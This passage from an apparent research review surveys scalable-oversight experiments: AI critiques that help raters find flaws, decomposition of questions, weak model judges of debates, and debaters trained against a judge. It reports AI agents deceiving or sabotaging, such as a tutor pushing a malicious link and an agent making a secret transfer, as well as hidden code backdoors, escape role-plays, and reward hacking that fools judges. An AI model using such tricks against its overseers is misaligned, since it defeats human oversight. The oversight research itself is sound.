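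## Experiments in which people get critiques or smaller questions

Researchers have also tested whether critiques and decomposition help people find errors without a debate.

### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. In one example, the task is to describe the setting of a story about a quiet king, whom the narrator finally calls "Minecraft Steve". According to the summary, the story takes place in a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game.

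In the trial, paid raters listed every flaw they could find in summaries of passages of roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words. They had no time limit but were told to read only as much of the passage as they needed. For some summaries, they also saw up to eight critiques written by the best model, which they could copy, edit or ignore. With these critiques, raters listed about 50% more flaws. The biggest increase was in minor flaws and omissions, but the numbers of serious flaws and inaccuracies they listed also rose.

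A longer list could just mean that raters had accepted bad critiques. To check this, Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries, each with a hard-to-spot flaw. The writers then checked whether raters had found the planted flaw and whether their other criticisms were valid.

| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Raters found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
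| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

This is good evidence that critiques help people notice flaws that someone has tried to hide. Given the standard errors, the benefit could be anywhere from about 4 to 32 percentage points. Even with critiques, raters missed more than half of the planted flaws.

The share of criticisms that were valid hardly changed, but the lists grew longer, so the number of invalid criticisms also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Every summary in this comparison had a flaw, so the comparison does not show how often critiques would lead someone to reject a good summary. Raters gave model-written summaries an average of 4.9 out of 7 when they had critiques, down from 5.6 without them. Some of that drop was probably deserved, but we can't tell how much without a gold label for each summary.

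### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

A critic can help only with flaws that it describes. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared how well a model wrote summaries, judged whether a summary had any flaw, and wrote critiques that named one. They trained a single model on all of these tasks, so a weaker critic model could not explain a gap between judging and criticising.

Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even of their own summaries, which were harder to criticise than those of smaller models. However, Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that the quality of the critiques was catching up with the accuracy of the models' yes-or-no judgments. They conclude that even large models may have relevant knowledge that their critiques leave out.

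A judge who learns only that an answer is flawed has to take this on trust. Bob was in a similar position when he knew that Alice's conclusion was false but could not say which of her 100 steps was wrong. The gap may also arise because a model learns that vague or very short summaries tend to be flawed, and so judges many of them correctly without identifying any particular flaw. In that case, the model would have no hidden knowledge to put into a better critique. The models were also from 2022 and learned to criticise by imitating people, so the gap may differ in current systems.

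### Critiques of code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested critiques on programs that ChatGPT had written for real users. They used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to find bugs. In one example, the task was to write a function that opens only files inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's full path started with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that another folder whose name began with "safedir" would also pass, so a user could open files outside the permitted folder.

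The researchers paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in other programs and describe each one. Different contractors then reviewed the programs. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT both caught far more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did. The contractors who planted the bugs had tried to pick ones that an AI critic missed at least once in three attempts, which should have made the task harder for the models.

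McAleese and colleagues found that the reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments. The reviewers also sometimes didn't know a particular software library, and some of the bugs were hard to find. Contractors who compared critiques without knowing who had written them preferred CriticGPT's to a person's more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on naturally occurring ones. But a person had already caught all of the naturally occurring bugs once, so they were probably easier for people to find than a typical bug.

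The models also reported many more trivial or nonexistent bugs than people did. CriticGPT raised fewer of these false alarms than ChatGPT, but still a lot. This matters because most programs may be sound. Suppose 75 out of 100 programs are sound, and a critic reports a serious bug in 80% of the faulty ones and 30% of the sound ones. A reviewer who believes every report will correctly reject 20 faulty programs but also reject 22 or 23 sound ones.

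A person can reduce false alarms by checking the critic's work. Some reviewers edited CriticGPT's critiques, often deleting comments and less often adding them. The edited critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's and had fewer false alarms. Compared with critiques by people working alone, they were more complete but had more false alarms. So the reviewers helped mainly by removing false alarms, not by finding bugs that CriticGPT had missed.

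McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater looked at the answer and the critique, and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of these cases. Second raters who saw "flawless" answers without critiques did so 6% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the critic chose which answers to flag, and it may have picked bad ones that the second rater would have marked down anyway. Some raters may also have believed a false criticism.

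Another way to deal with false alarms is to have a model criticise the critique. Saunders and colleagues used a simple form of this, in which the model scored how valid and helpful each critique was and showed raters the scores. They did not compare these raters with others who saw no scores, so the trial does not show whether the scores helped. McAleese and colleagues tested only one round of critiques and did not know when another would be worth adding.

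AI critics may also be less useful to experts. Recchia and colleagues tested leading models from early 2025 on sets of flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, and human experts did better than the best model on some of the sets. Those comparisons need repeating with newer models. In the trials by Saunders and McAleese, the raters were competent but not specialists, and they judged short texts or programs in which someone could point to the flaw.

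### Evidence without a verdict

A critique tells the judge that something is wrong, which may mislead the judge if the critic is mistaken. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested whether people do better if an assistant shows them evidence and leaves the conclusion to them. Raters decided whether 1,918 sentences were accurate. The sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot (then called Bard) gave in late 2023 and early 2024, and specially trained fact-checkers supplied the labels treated as correct.

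The assistant, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into factual claims and searched the web for evidence on each. It selected quotations, explained what they implied, and gave a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed as its confidence. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for an average rater working alone. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better.

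The researchers then gave different groups of raters different parts of the assistant's output. These are some of the results for the 280 hard sentences:

| What raters saw | Overall accuracy | When the assistant was right | When the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
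| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two opposing cases, as in a one-turn debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row and the assistant's own accuracy. Seeing the assistant's reasoning and verdicts helped raters most when the assistant was right and hurt them most when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy barely changed. Also showing them its confidence did not prevent this, nor did offering a bonus worth an extra hour's pay for accurate ratings.

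Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. The quotations may have helped because raters can use them even if the assistant draws the wrong conclusion from them. Raters who saw only the search results had to find the relevant passages themselves and did no better than raters with no help. The debate may have failed to help partly because it gave raters twice as much text as any other version, and because nobody had trained the model to argue both sides.

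The benefit did not last into a later round, when raters without help scored 74.1% on the hard sentences and quotations no longer made a significant difference. The assistant's full output, with verdicts and confidence, now lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Practice on this and similar tasks is the most likely reason the unaided raters improved, but the participants also changed somewhat between rounds, which may account for some of the improvement.

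The study's main result may also partly reflect practice. When people rated the 280 hard sentences with the help of quotations and the assistant's verdicts were used for the rest, 91.3% of the final labels were correct, compared with 89.3% when people had no help. But the raters with help worked later, and some may have taken part in earlier rounds. In the last round, 90.5% of the final labels were correct with help and 90.3% without it.

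### People who each see only one part

In the trials described so far, people could look at the whole answer, but supporters of decomposition hope it will also let people supervise work that is too long for anyone to read. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried this with whole books in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. A version of GPT-3 summarised short sections, then summarised groups of those summaries, until one summary covered the book. Raters compared each summary only with the passages or summaries it was made from, so they could give feedback without reading the book.

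The final summaries were usually sensible, but matched the quality of human ones for only about 5% of books. The work shows that people can train a model this way, but not that they catch more errors than readers of the whole book would. A rater higher up the tree sees the summary of chapter 3 but not the chapter itself, and so has no way to notice if the summary names the wrong murderer.

Ought tested piecemeal judgment more directly in an experiment it published in 2020. The researchers wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether that step was sound. Combining these judgments exposed some of the false claims, because their arguments contained an implausible step. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and when judgments are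 unreliable, the chance of an error grows with each step. Ought considered the method fragile even for arguments of only a few steps.

### Dividing questions between a model and people

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (May 2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried decomposition on a much wider range of questions. They used GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, and recruited laypeople online. The participants could search the web and consult other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone. On a test set of 952 questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time, while the majority answer of about three people was right 49.9% of the time.

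The researchers tested decomposition on questions where the model was least confident, since people seemed most likely to add something there. It worked as follows:

1. GPT-5-mini split the question into subtasks, about nine on average. It answered each one and gave a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. If its confidence in a subtask was below 0.8, a participant had to answer that subtask. Participants could also comment on the others or overrule the model's answers.
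3. GPT-5-mini combined all the answers into a final answer.

About 20% of subtasks went to people. The table gives majority-vote results for the 122 low-confidence questions in the test set. The last column covers a larger set of 195 questions, which includes pilot rounds.

| Questions | Number | People alone | Model alone | Decomposition | Subtasks sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (facts to look up) | 20 | 45.0% | 30.0% | 55.0% | 48.6% |
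| QuALITY (long stories) | 16 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.5% |
| BIG-Bench (puzzles and reasoning) | 46 | 28.3% | 26.1% | 26.1% | 23.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 12 | 50.0% | 33.3% | 8.3% | 21.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (specialist questions) | 11 | 0% | 0% | 18.2% | 32.6% |
| Hidden Agenda (deceptive AI tutor) | 7 | 57.1% | 85.7% | 0% | 4.0% |
| SHADE-Arena (sabotage by an AI agent) | 6 | 16.7% | 83.3% | 0% | 2.3% |
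| Web of Lies (AI arguing for falsehoods) | 4 | 100% | 75.0% | 0% | 12.5% |
| All | 122 | 35.2% | 37.7% | 29.5% | 20.0% |

Overall, decomposition did worse than either people or the model alone. Xu and colleagues write that it improved people's accuracy on these questions, but in the raw results accuracy fell from 35.2% to 29.5%. Accuracy reached about 39% only when the researchers used confidence scores to choose between the decomposed answer and the model's original one.

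The failures on deception came from how the model split the questions. In one transcript, an AI tutor talked about gardening while trying to get a user to click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini produced ten subtasks about topics such as weeds and ground cover, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the subtasks were about spreadsheet columns and payment checks rather than the secret transfer.

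These failures account for most of the overall deficit. Without the 17 deception questions, accuracy was 34.3% with decomposition, 32.4% for people alone and 30.5% for the model alone, differences of only two to four questions. Better instructions for splitting questions might fix the problem, but Xu and colleagues have not yet tested any.

On the science questions, some decompositions sent nothing to people because the model was at least 90% confident in every subtask, yet the final answer was wrong. The 0.8 confidence threshold therefore misses errors that the model makes with high confidence. The drop from 50.0% to 8.3% may overstate the harm, because the correct answer to every GPQA question was option 1, and people chose that option more often here than on other tests. Some of their unaided score may therefore reflect the order of the options.

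The clearest success was on FACTS Search, where questions often required several facts. People could look up the ones the model had low confidence in, and the model could then combine them. Even so, people working with the model answered two more questions out of 20 correctly than people working alone. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was also two questions, one about a note in a Scarlatti sonata and the other about textiles.

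### Whether decomposition focused attention on QuALITY

The QuALITY result looks like a large gain for people, from 37.5% to 62.5%, but they were given almost none of the subtasks. Xu and colleagues suggest that decomposition helped by directing people's attention to the relevant passages of a long story.

The design gives little support to this explanation. People had to answer about one of the roughly 200 subtasks for QuALITY questions. GPT-5-mini answered nearly all the rest and wrote the final answer. Participants' attention could hardly have affected the result unless they often overruled the model. A simpler explanation is that the decomposed score is close to the model's own, which was also 62.5%.

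The model alone and decomposition each gave correct answers to ten of the 16 questions. The study reports that at least one of them was right on 75% of the questions, or 12, so decomposition must have corrected two of the model's mistakes and introduced two new ones.

Knowing where to look may still help people. In another part of the study, people saw the model's two most likely answers, with short explanations, and then answered for themselves. They answered 56.2% of the QuALITY questions correctly. Xu and colleagues think people learned from the suggested answers what to look for in the story, though some may simply have copied them. To test whether decomposition can help in the same way, researchers could show people the subtasks and relevant passages, hide the model's answers, and ask people to write the final answer themselves.

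### Catching the model's errors

For the 122 low-confidence questions, the published figures make it possible to separate those that the model got right from those that it got wrong:

| Method | Correct when the model was right (46) | Correct when the model was wrong (76) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 24 | 19 |
| People shown the model's two likeliest answers | 30 | 17 |
| Decomposition | 18 | 18 |

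Neither kind of help led to more corrections of the model's errors. Counting individual answers instead of majority votes gives slightly higher figures with help, but the differences could easily be due to chance. When the model was wrong, 61% of people who saw its two answers adopted one of its suggestions.

Xu and colleagues found no such over-reliance with decomposition, which they attribute to participants not seeing the model's answers. But they describe an interface that displayed an answer for each subtask. The comparison is also hard to interpret because GPT-5-mini, not the participant, wrote the final answer.

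People could have helped on 85 of the 952 questions in the study's full test set (8.9%), where they were right and the model was wrong. But the best system for choosing between their answers and the model's by confidence gave only nine of those 85 questions to people. On the other 76, the model's average confidence was 0.70, too high for the system to pass them on. The model's confidence was unrelated to whether it was right about deception.

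### How the evidence for critiques and decomposition compares

There is very little direct evidence that decomposition helps people catch convincing errors. In Ought's experiment, people working one step at a time exposed some false claims, but not reliably. Wu and colleagues showed that people can give useful feedback on parts of a book, but did not measure how many errors those people caught. In the 2026 study, decomposition corrected no more of the model's mistakes than people did alone. The fact-checking assistant also divided sentences into claims, but showing raters those claims and the assistant's reasoning did not help significantly more than showing them quotations.

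The evidence for critiques is stronger. Raters found 45% of the planted flaws in summaries when they had critiques and 27% when they didn't, and critiques helped programmers write more complete code reviews. The people who wrote the misleading summaries tried to make the flaws hard to find, so these summaries are a closer match to convincing falsehoods than questions on which a model is merely unsure. The code result is weaker evidence about convincing falsehoods because the programs in those reviews had naturally occurring bugs that a person had already caught once.

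The critique trials mostly counted the flaws that people found, while the decomposition study scored final answers, so the results do not prove that critiques are the better method. A reviewer who finds more real bugs may also reject more sound programs, and neither critique trial reported how often people with and without help accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones. A fair comparison would give the same mix of right and wrong answers to people with critiques, people with smaller questions and people with neither, and record both kinds of mistake.

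## Experiments in which a weaker model replaces the human judge

Comparing several protocols fairly takes thousands of verdicts, and human judges are slow and expensive. Many researchers therefore use a language model as the judge, one weaker than the models it judges. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, 2024) tested six ways of reaching a verdict on nine sets of questions, which took about five million model calls. Rahman's trial, by comparison, had 896 sessions with people.

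Researchers can also measure how much weaker a model judge is than the debaters by having each answer the same questions alone. They can give the same debates to a second judge, or rerun the first judge with new instructions, since no memory of the first run carries over.

The drawback is that a model may not make the same mistakes as a person. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lianmin Zheng and others in which strong model judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, but tended to favor longer answers, answers in certain positions, and their own output. The cases where such judges disagree with people could still be mostly plausible falsehoods. GPT-4o and the human judges were about equally accurate on Rahman's COVID-19 debates, but they may have got different claims wrong.

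Developers who use RLAIF already have a model rate the answers, so for them an experiment with a model judge tests the kind of judge they would use rather than a substitute for a human.

### Nine sets of questions

In three of Kenton's nine question sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In five others, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge had access to the same information as the debaters. The ninth combined text with pictures. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models, all from 2024 or earlier.

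Judges were generally more accurate with debate than with a consultant who argued for the wrong answer half of the time. Kenton and colleagues consider this a weak baseline, so they also had each judge answer the questions with no help. This is how debate compared with no help:

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
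| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative judges here because they were weaker than the debaters but could still follow their arguments. When no information was hidden from these judges, debate helped them little or not at all. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to use the arguments, like the small models in Carro's experiments that became less accurate after reading a debate.

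Even when debate helped, every judge did better when it could read the article. Kenton and colleagues also note that in Khan's experiments, quotations alone seemed to help judges more than quotations with arguments. This suggests that debate on these tasks works largely by finding the right passage.

Judges did about as well after one round as after three, and choosing the most persuasive of four drafts for each argument did not significantly change their accuracy.

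### Debates in which the judge ignored the flaw

To see why debates failed, Kenton and colleagues read 24 transcripts in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest judge, had picked the wrong answer. Half came from a logic test called PrOntoQA. Each question gives a list of invented facts, such as "Fae is a cat", and asks what follows from them. One debater defends a valid chain of reasoning and the other defends a version with some statements reversed.

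In 11 of these 12 debates, the judge made a logical error, even though it was the same model as the debaters. The honest debater had often correctly named the flaw in the other side's argument, as the theory of debate requires, but the judge still ruled against it. A careful person might well have followed these short chains of reasoning, so a model may be a poor substitute for a human judge here.

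The other 12 debates came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Six of the questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer. In two other debates the honest debater argued badly, in two the judge considered only part of the question, and in one the judge made a logical error. The remaining question couldn't be settled without outside information. All 24 debates were chosen because they failed, so they don't show how often judges overlook a flaw that a debater has pointed out.

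### Letting the model choose its answer

Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, in which a model argues for the answer it would itself give. Judges were about as likely to believe the consultant when it was wrong as when it was right, so training on their verdicts could reinforce the consultant's mistakes.

In open debate, a second model argued against the first one's answer. Judges then caught many more of the wrong answers but rejected somewhat more of the right ones. Overall accuracy was no higher than with open consultancy, and often lower, because most answers were right. On the text questions with nothing hidden, the first model's answer was correct 84% of the time, so each percentage point of accuracy lost on right answers cancels out about five points gained on wrong ones (84/16). A developer mainly worried about rewarding falsehoods might still prefer debate.

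The second model had to object even when the first was right, which probably caused some of the false rejections. Elasky and colleagues removed this requirement in their 2026 experiments.

### A critic that is free to agree

In Elasky's version of debate, a model called the proposer solves a problem. A critic, another copy of the same model, states whether the solution is right, and both argue their positions for two rounds. A weaker judge then accepts or rejects the solution. Nothing is hidden from the judge. The baseline, open consultancy, uses the same solution but has no critic.

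The tasks were 976 programming problems, with hidden tests to supply the gold label, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In these puzzles, the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. The main measure was macro-F1, on which a judge who accepts everything does badly. The table gives gains in hundredths of macro-F1, which I call points:

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Solved alone by debater / judge | Gain from debate (95% interval) |
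|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

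On the first three pairings, debate reduced false acceptances by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and left false rejections about the same. On the last two it made no significant difference.

Debate's 14-point gain over consultancy on code depended partly on the judge's instructions to distrust the proposer's defense and work through an example itself. In a sample of debates that had gone wrong, the judge tended to invent counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes, and used them to overrule two debaters who both called the solution correct. Simpler instructions raised macro-F1 from 0.69 to 0.77 with consultancy, but only from 0.83 to 0.85 with debate. This cut the gain to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable figure. They did not repeat this test on the puzzles.

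Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. On the three pairings where debate helped, judges who saw only the solution and that statement gave the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Extra text alone doesn't explain the gain. When the researchers added a second consultant instead of a critic on the two Qwen pairings, macro-F1 did not change significantly on one and fell by 5.6 points on the other.

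The effect of a critique also depends on how strict the judge was without it. Showing the judge a single critique alongside the solution reduced the share of wrong solutions accepted by 35.0 percentage points for Qwen3.5-35B and 20.5 points for Gemini 3 Flash. Opus 4.5 had been too strict, and a critique increased its acceptance of right solutions by 33.3 points and of wrong ones by 8.5 points, though the latter is a difference of only about four puzzles.

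### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and if the judge checks the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at checking solutions, so it had little to add. Their debaters were still better at checking than at producing solutions, as were all the others, so that advantage alone does not satisfy the first condition.

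For the second condition, the researchers reviewed transcripts and recorded whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. When the verdict was correct, the judges that benefited from debate had usually worked through the problem, with or without a critic. The other two judges did this much less often with a critic. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. These rates cover only correct verdicts, so they don't show how often judges worked through the problem before reaching a wrong one.

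A further test supports the first condition. The researchers gave the larger Qwen model's debates on code to a stronger judge, a copy of the debaters' own model. These are the macro-F1 scores under the original instructions:

| What the judge saw | Weaker judge (35B) | Stronger judge (122B) |
|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Open consultancy | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Solution and one critique | 0.85 | 0.85 |
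| Full debate | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The stronger judge did much better than the weaker one in consultancy, which has no critic, but hardly any better in debate, so debate's gain over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3.

The evidence for the second condition is weaker. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis because they have only five pairings. Both conditions held on the same three pairings and failed on the same two, so we can't tell from these results whether both are necessary. In principle, a judge that blindly copied a better critic would also become more accurate.

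In the pairings where debate helped, judges that saw the critic's arguments scored within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1. A developer could therefore have got labels of about the same quality by using the critic's verdicts without the judge. The judge becomes useful if the critic might lie, because a judge that checks the critic's claims has some chance of detecting the lie. This experiment didn't test that, since the critics argued for their own views and weren't told to mislead.

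### Larger gaps between judge and debaters

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the chance of successful oversight falls as the stronger model pulls further ahead. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the opponent's rating is higher by *d* points, a player's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)),

which is 50% when the ratings are equal and about 9% when the opponent is 400 points ahead.

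Engels and colleagues had models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. One was debate, with the judge as the overseer. In the other three, the overseer had to identify a secret killer among the players (the party game Mafia), find a backdoor hidden in a program, or stop an AI from escaping in a role-play. The researchers rated each model in both roles and fitted lines relating those ratings to the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena.

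From these lines they calculated the chance of success when the model to be overseen is 400 points ahead in general capability. The calculation allows a chain of steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, and the estimates use the best number of steps for each game:

| Game | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
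| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden backdoors | 10.0% |
| Escape role-play | 9.4% |

At this gap, the estimate for debate is barely better than chance, because a judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, though debate still appears to be by far the safest. These figures are also extrapolated from single steps, and nobody tested a whole chain. The opponents misled the overseer because they were instructed to, and models trained to deceive might mislead it more effectively.

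In Engels's debates, a judge's rating rose with its general capability on most of the question sets, while the debaters' ratings hardly changed. This seems to conflict with Elasky's finding that a stronger judge did no better once it had seen a critique. The difference may come from the format. Elasky's critic gave its own opinion, which even a weak judge could adopt, whereas Engels's debaters always defended opposite answers, so the judge had to work out which side was right.

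In the backdoor game, more capable models more often wrote backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker models. This is encouraging for detecting plausible falsehoods, though the backdoors were simple and often obvious to people.

### Models that cooperate to settle a disagreement

In a debate, a weak judge may have to settle a dispute that it doesn't understand. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tried having the models settle it themselves:

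1. Two different models answer a question independently. The researchers kept only questions on which they disagreed and one of them was right.
2. Each model reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, the specific point on which the disagreement depends.
3. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They continue until they agree, for at most five turns.
4. A weaker judge reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

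The 620 questions came from three sets of very difficult exam questions. The pairs of models were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. Average accuracy was as follows:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed sides | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who do not interact | 57.0% |
| Cooperation | 62.1% |
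| First answer of the better model, no judge | 64.6% |

Cooperation was on average 12.9 percentage points more accurate than debate. The gain was 4.3 points for the first pair of models and 21.3 for the second. But debate was a weak baseline, since it did no better than picking one of the two models' answers at random. Using two separate consultants came within about five points of cooperation. Always taking the better model's first answer would have been slightly more accurate than any of the protocols, although a user would need to know which model was better.

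The judge also had very little to do. The protocol is supposed to leave it with one small point to check, but the models nearly always agreed first. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the models agreed in 607 of 619 cases, and it accepted their shared answer in 605 of those. Jiang and colleagues warn of "agreement traps", in which both models settle on the wrong answer, and this judge would have accepted almost all of them.

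Jiang and colleagues assume the models are honest and say dishonest ones would undermine both cooperation and debate, so the result mainly shows how well two honest models can correct each other. Cooperation's advantage also disappeared with more capable judges, which did slightly better with debate when GPT-4o and Claude were the advisers.

### Solutions with the errors marked

To tell whether a judge rejected a solution for the right reason, researchers need to know where the real error is.

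*FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia and colleagues, contains long solutions to problems in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and Lojban. Experts confirmed that a solution was correct or identified what was wrong with it, and in the law, surgery and Lojban sets they labeled every sentence. Models made some of the errors unintentionally, and models or experts inserted the others deliberately.

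Recchia and colleagues tested eight models on two tasks. The first was to say whether a solution (or, in some sets, a sentence) was right or flawed, which they scored with the F1 for right ones. The second was to name the error in a flawed one. These are some of the best model scores, with those of human experts who attempted the same tasks:

| Material | Right or flawed: model / experts | Named the error: model / experts |
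|---|---|---|
| Medical exam solutions | 0.94 / 0.55 | 80% / 34% |
| Graduate science solutions | 0.80 / – | 69% / – |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 0.97 / 0.89 | 77% / 60% |
| Arguments with the right verdict but a wrong reason | – | 40% / 26% |
| Sentences about surgery | 0.94 / 0.94 | 82% / 85% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 0.90 / 0.92 | 87% / 87% |

The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so newer ones may do better. The medical comparison probably understates what experts can do, because it compares one clinician with a gold label based on several clinicians' views. Another model decided whether each description matched the expert's, which adds some error.

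The fourth row matters most for debate because a debater may defend the right side with a false reason. Both models and programmers usually failed to identify what was wrong with such arguments. If judges reward these arguments, training could teach debaters to invent objections even when they are on the right side.

The data could also help explain why a protocol fails on harder questions. Judges might find the arguments more difficult to follow, or the debaters might rely more on false objections. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by comparing the debaters' objections with the errors that experts marked.

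### Which findings researchers have tested on people

Kenton, Elasky, Engels and Jiang all used only model judges. The human trials described earlier cover some of the same questions:

| Finding with model judges | Evidence from people |
|---|---|
| Debate beats a consultant who is wrong half the time | Khan and Rahman found this; Michael found it with human debaters but not with GPT-4; Carro's comparison was inconclusive |
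| Debate helps most when the judge cannot see the source | The human trials fit this pattern, but they differ in many other ways |
| One critique works as well as a full debate | Critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but those trials did not include debate |
| The critic must be better than the judge, and the judge must check its claims | Not tested directly |
| Success falls as the capability gap grows | Not tested directly |
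| Cooperation beats debate | Not tested in these trials |

The finding about a single critique may not apply to people. Some of Michael's judges made mistakes because they stopped before anyone could rebut a lie. Elasky's critics had no reason to lie, so the judges in that study had less need to hear a rebuttal.

People may also fail Elasky's second condition. In Jain's study, raters who saw a mistaken assistant's reasoning and verdict did worse than unaided raters, which suggests that some accepted its conclusion without checking it. Researchers could test this by giving people both sound and mistaken critiques of the same solutions and recording whether they check the critic's claim before deciding.

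## Experiments in which models are trained against the judge

Elasky's experiments used models that had not been trained to win the judge's verdict. If a developer used those verdicts as rewards, training would change the models, and the judge would soon face arguments unlike the ones it handled well in the test.

A judge might accept 90% of right answers and 20% of ordinary wrong ones, but 95% of wrong answers that contain a certain trick, such as a claim that an expert has already checked the solution. If 1% of the model's wrong answers contain the trick before training, the judge will accept only about 21% of wrong answers in a test at that point. But a wrong answer with the trick earns an average reward of 0.95, while a right answer earns 0.90. Training favors whatever earns more, so the trick will spread, even to questions the model could have solved. Wen's experiment with RLHF showed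 that human verdicts can have a similar effect. A critic might expose the trick, but if the critic is also being trained, it can learn tricks too.

### How reward hacking shows in the numbers

Researchers can watch for reward hacking on tasks with an answer key, as long as they keep the key out of the training. They track the reward, the model's true accuracy, and how well the judge's verdicts agree with the gold labels. In this invented example, each column covers 100 answers:

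| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted / rejected | 63 / 7 | 57 / 3 |
| Wrong answers accepted / rejected | 9 / 21 | 32 / 8 |
| Reward (share accepted) | 72% | 89% |
| Model's accuracy | 70% | 60% |
| Agreement of verdicts with gold labels (MCC) | 0.61 | 0.23 |

The model has got worse even though its reward has risen, and the judge now accepts 80% of wrong answers instead of 30%.

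The last row gives the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). If the judge accepts *a* right answers and rejects *b*, and accepts *c* wrong answers and rejects *d*, then

MCC = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)].

The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as a fall in this coefficient during training. The coefficient also falls when a critic persuades the judge to reject correct answers, but the solver's reward then goes down instead of up.

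### Debaters trained on stories

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first clear gain from debate training. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate the QuALITY reading questions against copies of itself. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had fine-tuned on human verdicts from Michael's and Khan's trials, could not read the story. For each turn, the model wrote two drafts, and the training made it more likely to write the one that left the judge more confident in the model's side. The debaters' training used no answer key.

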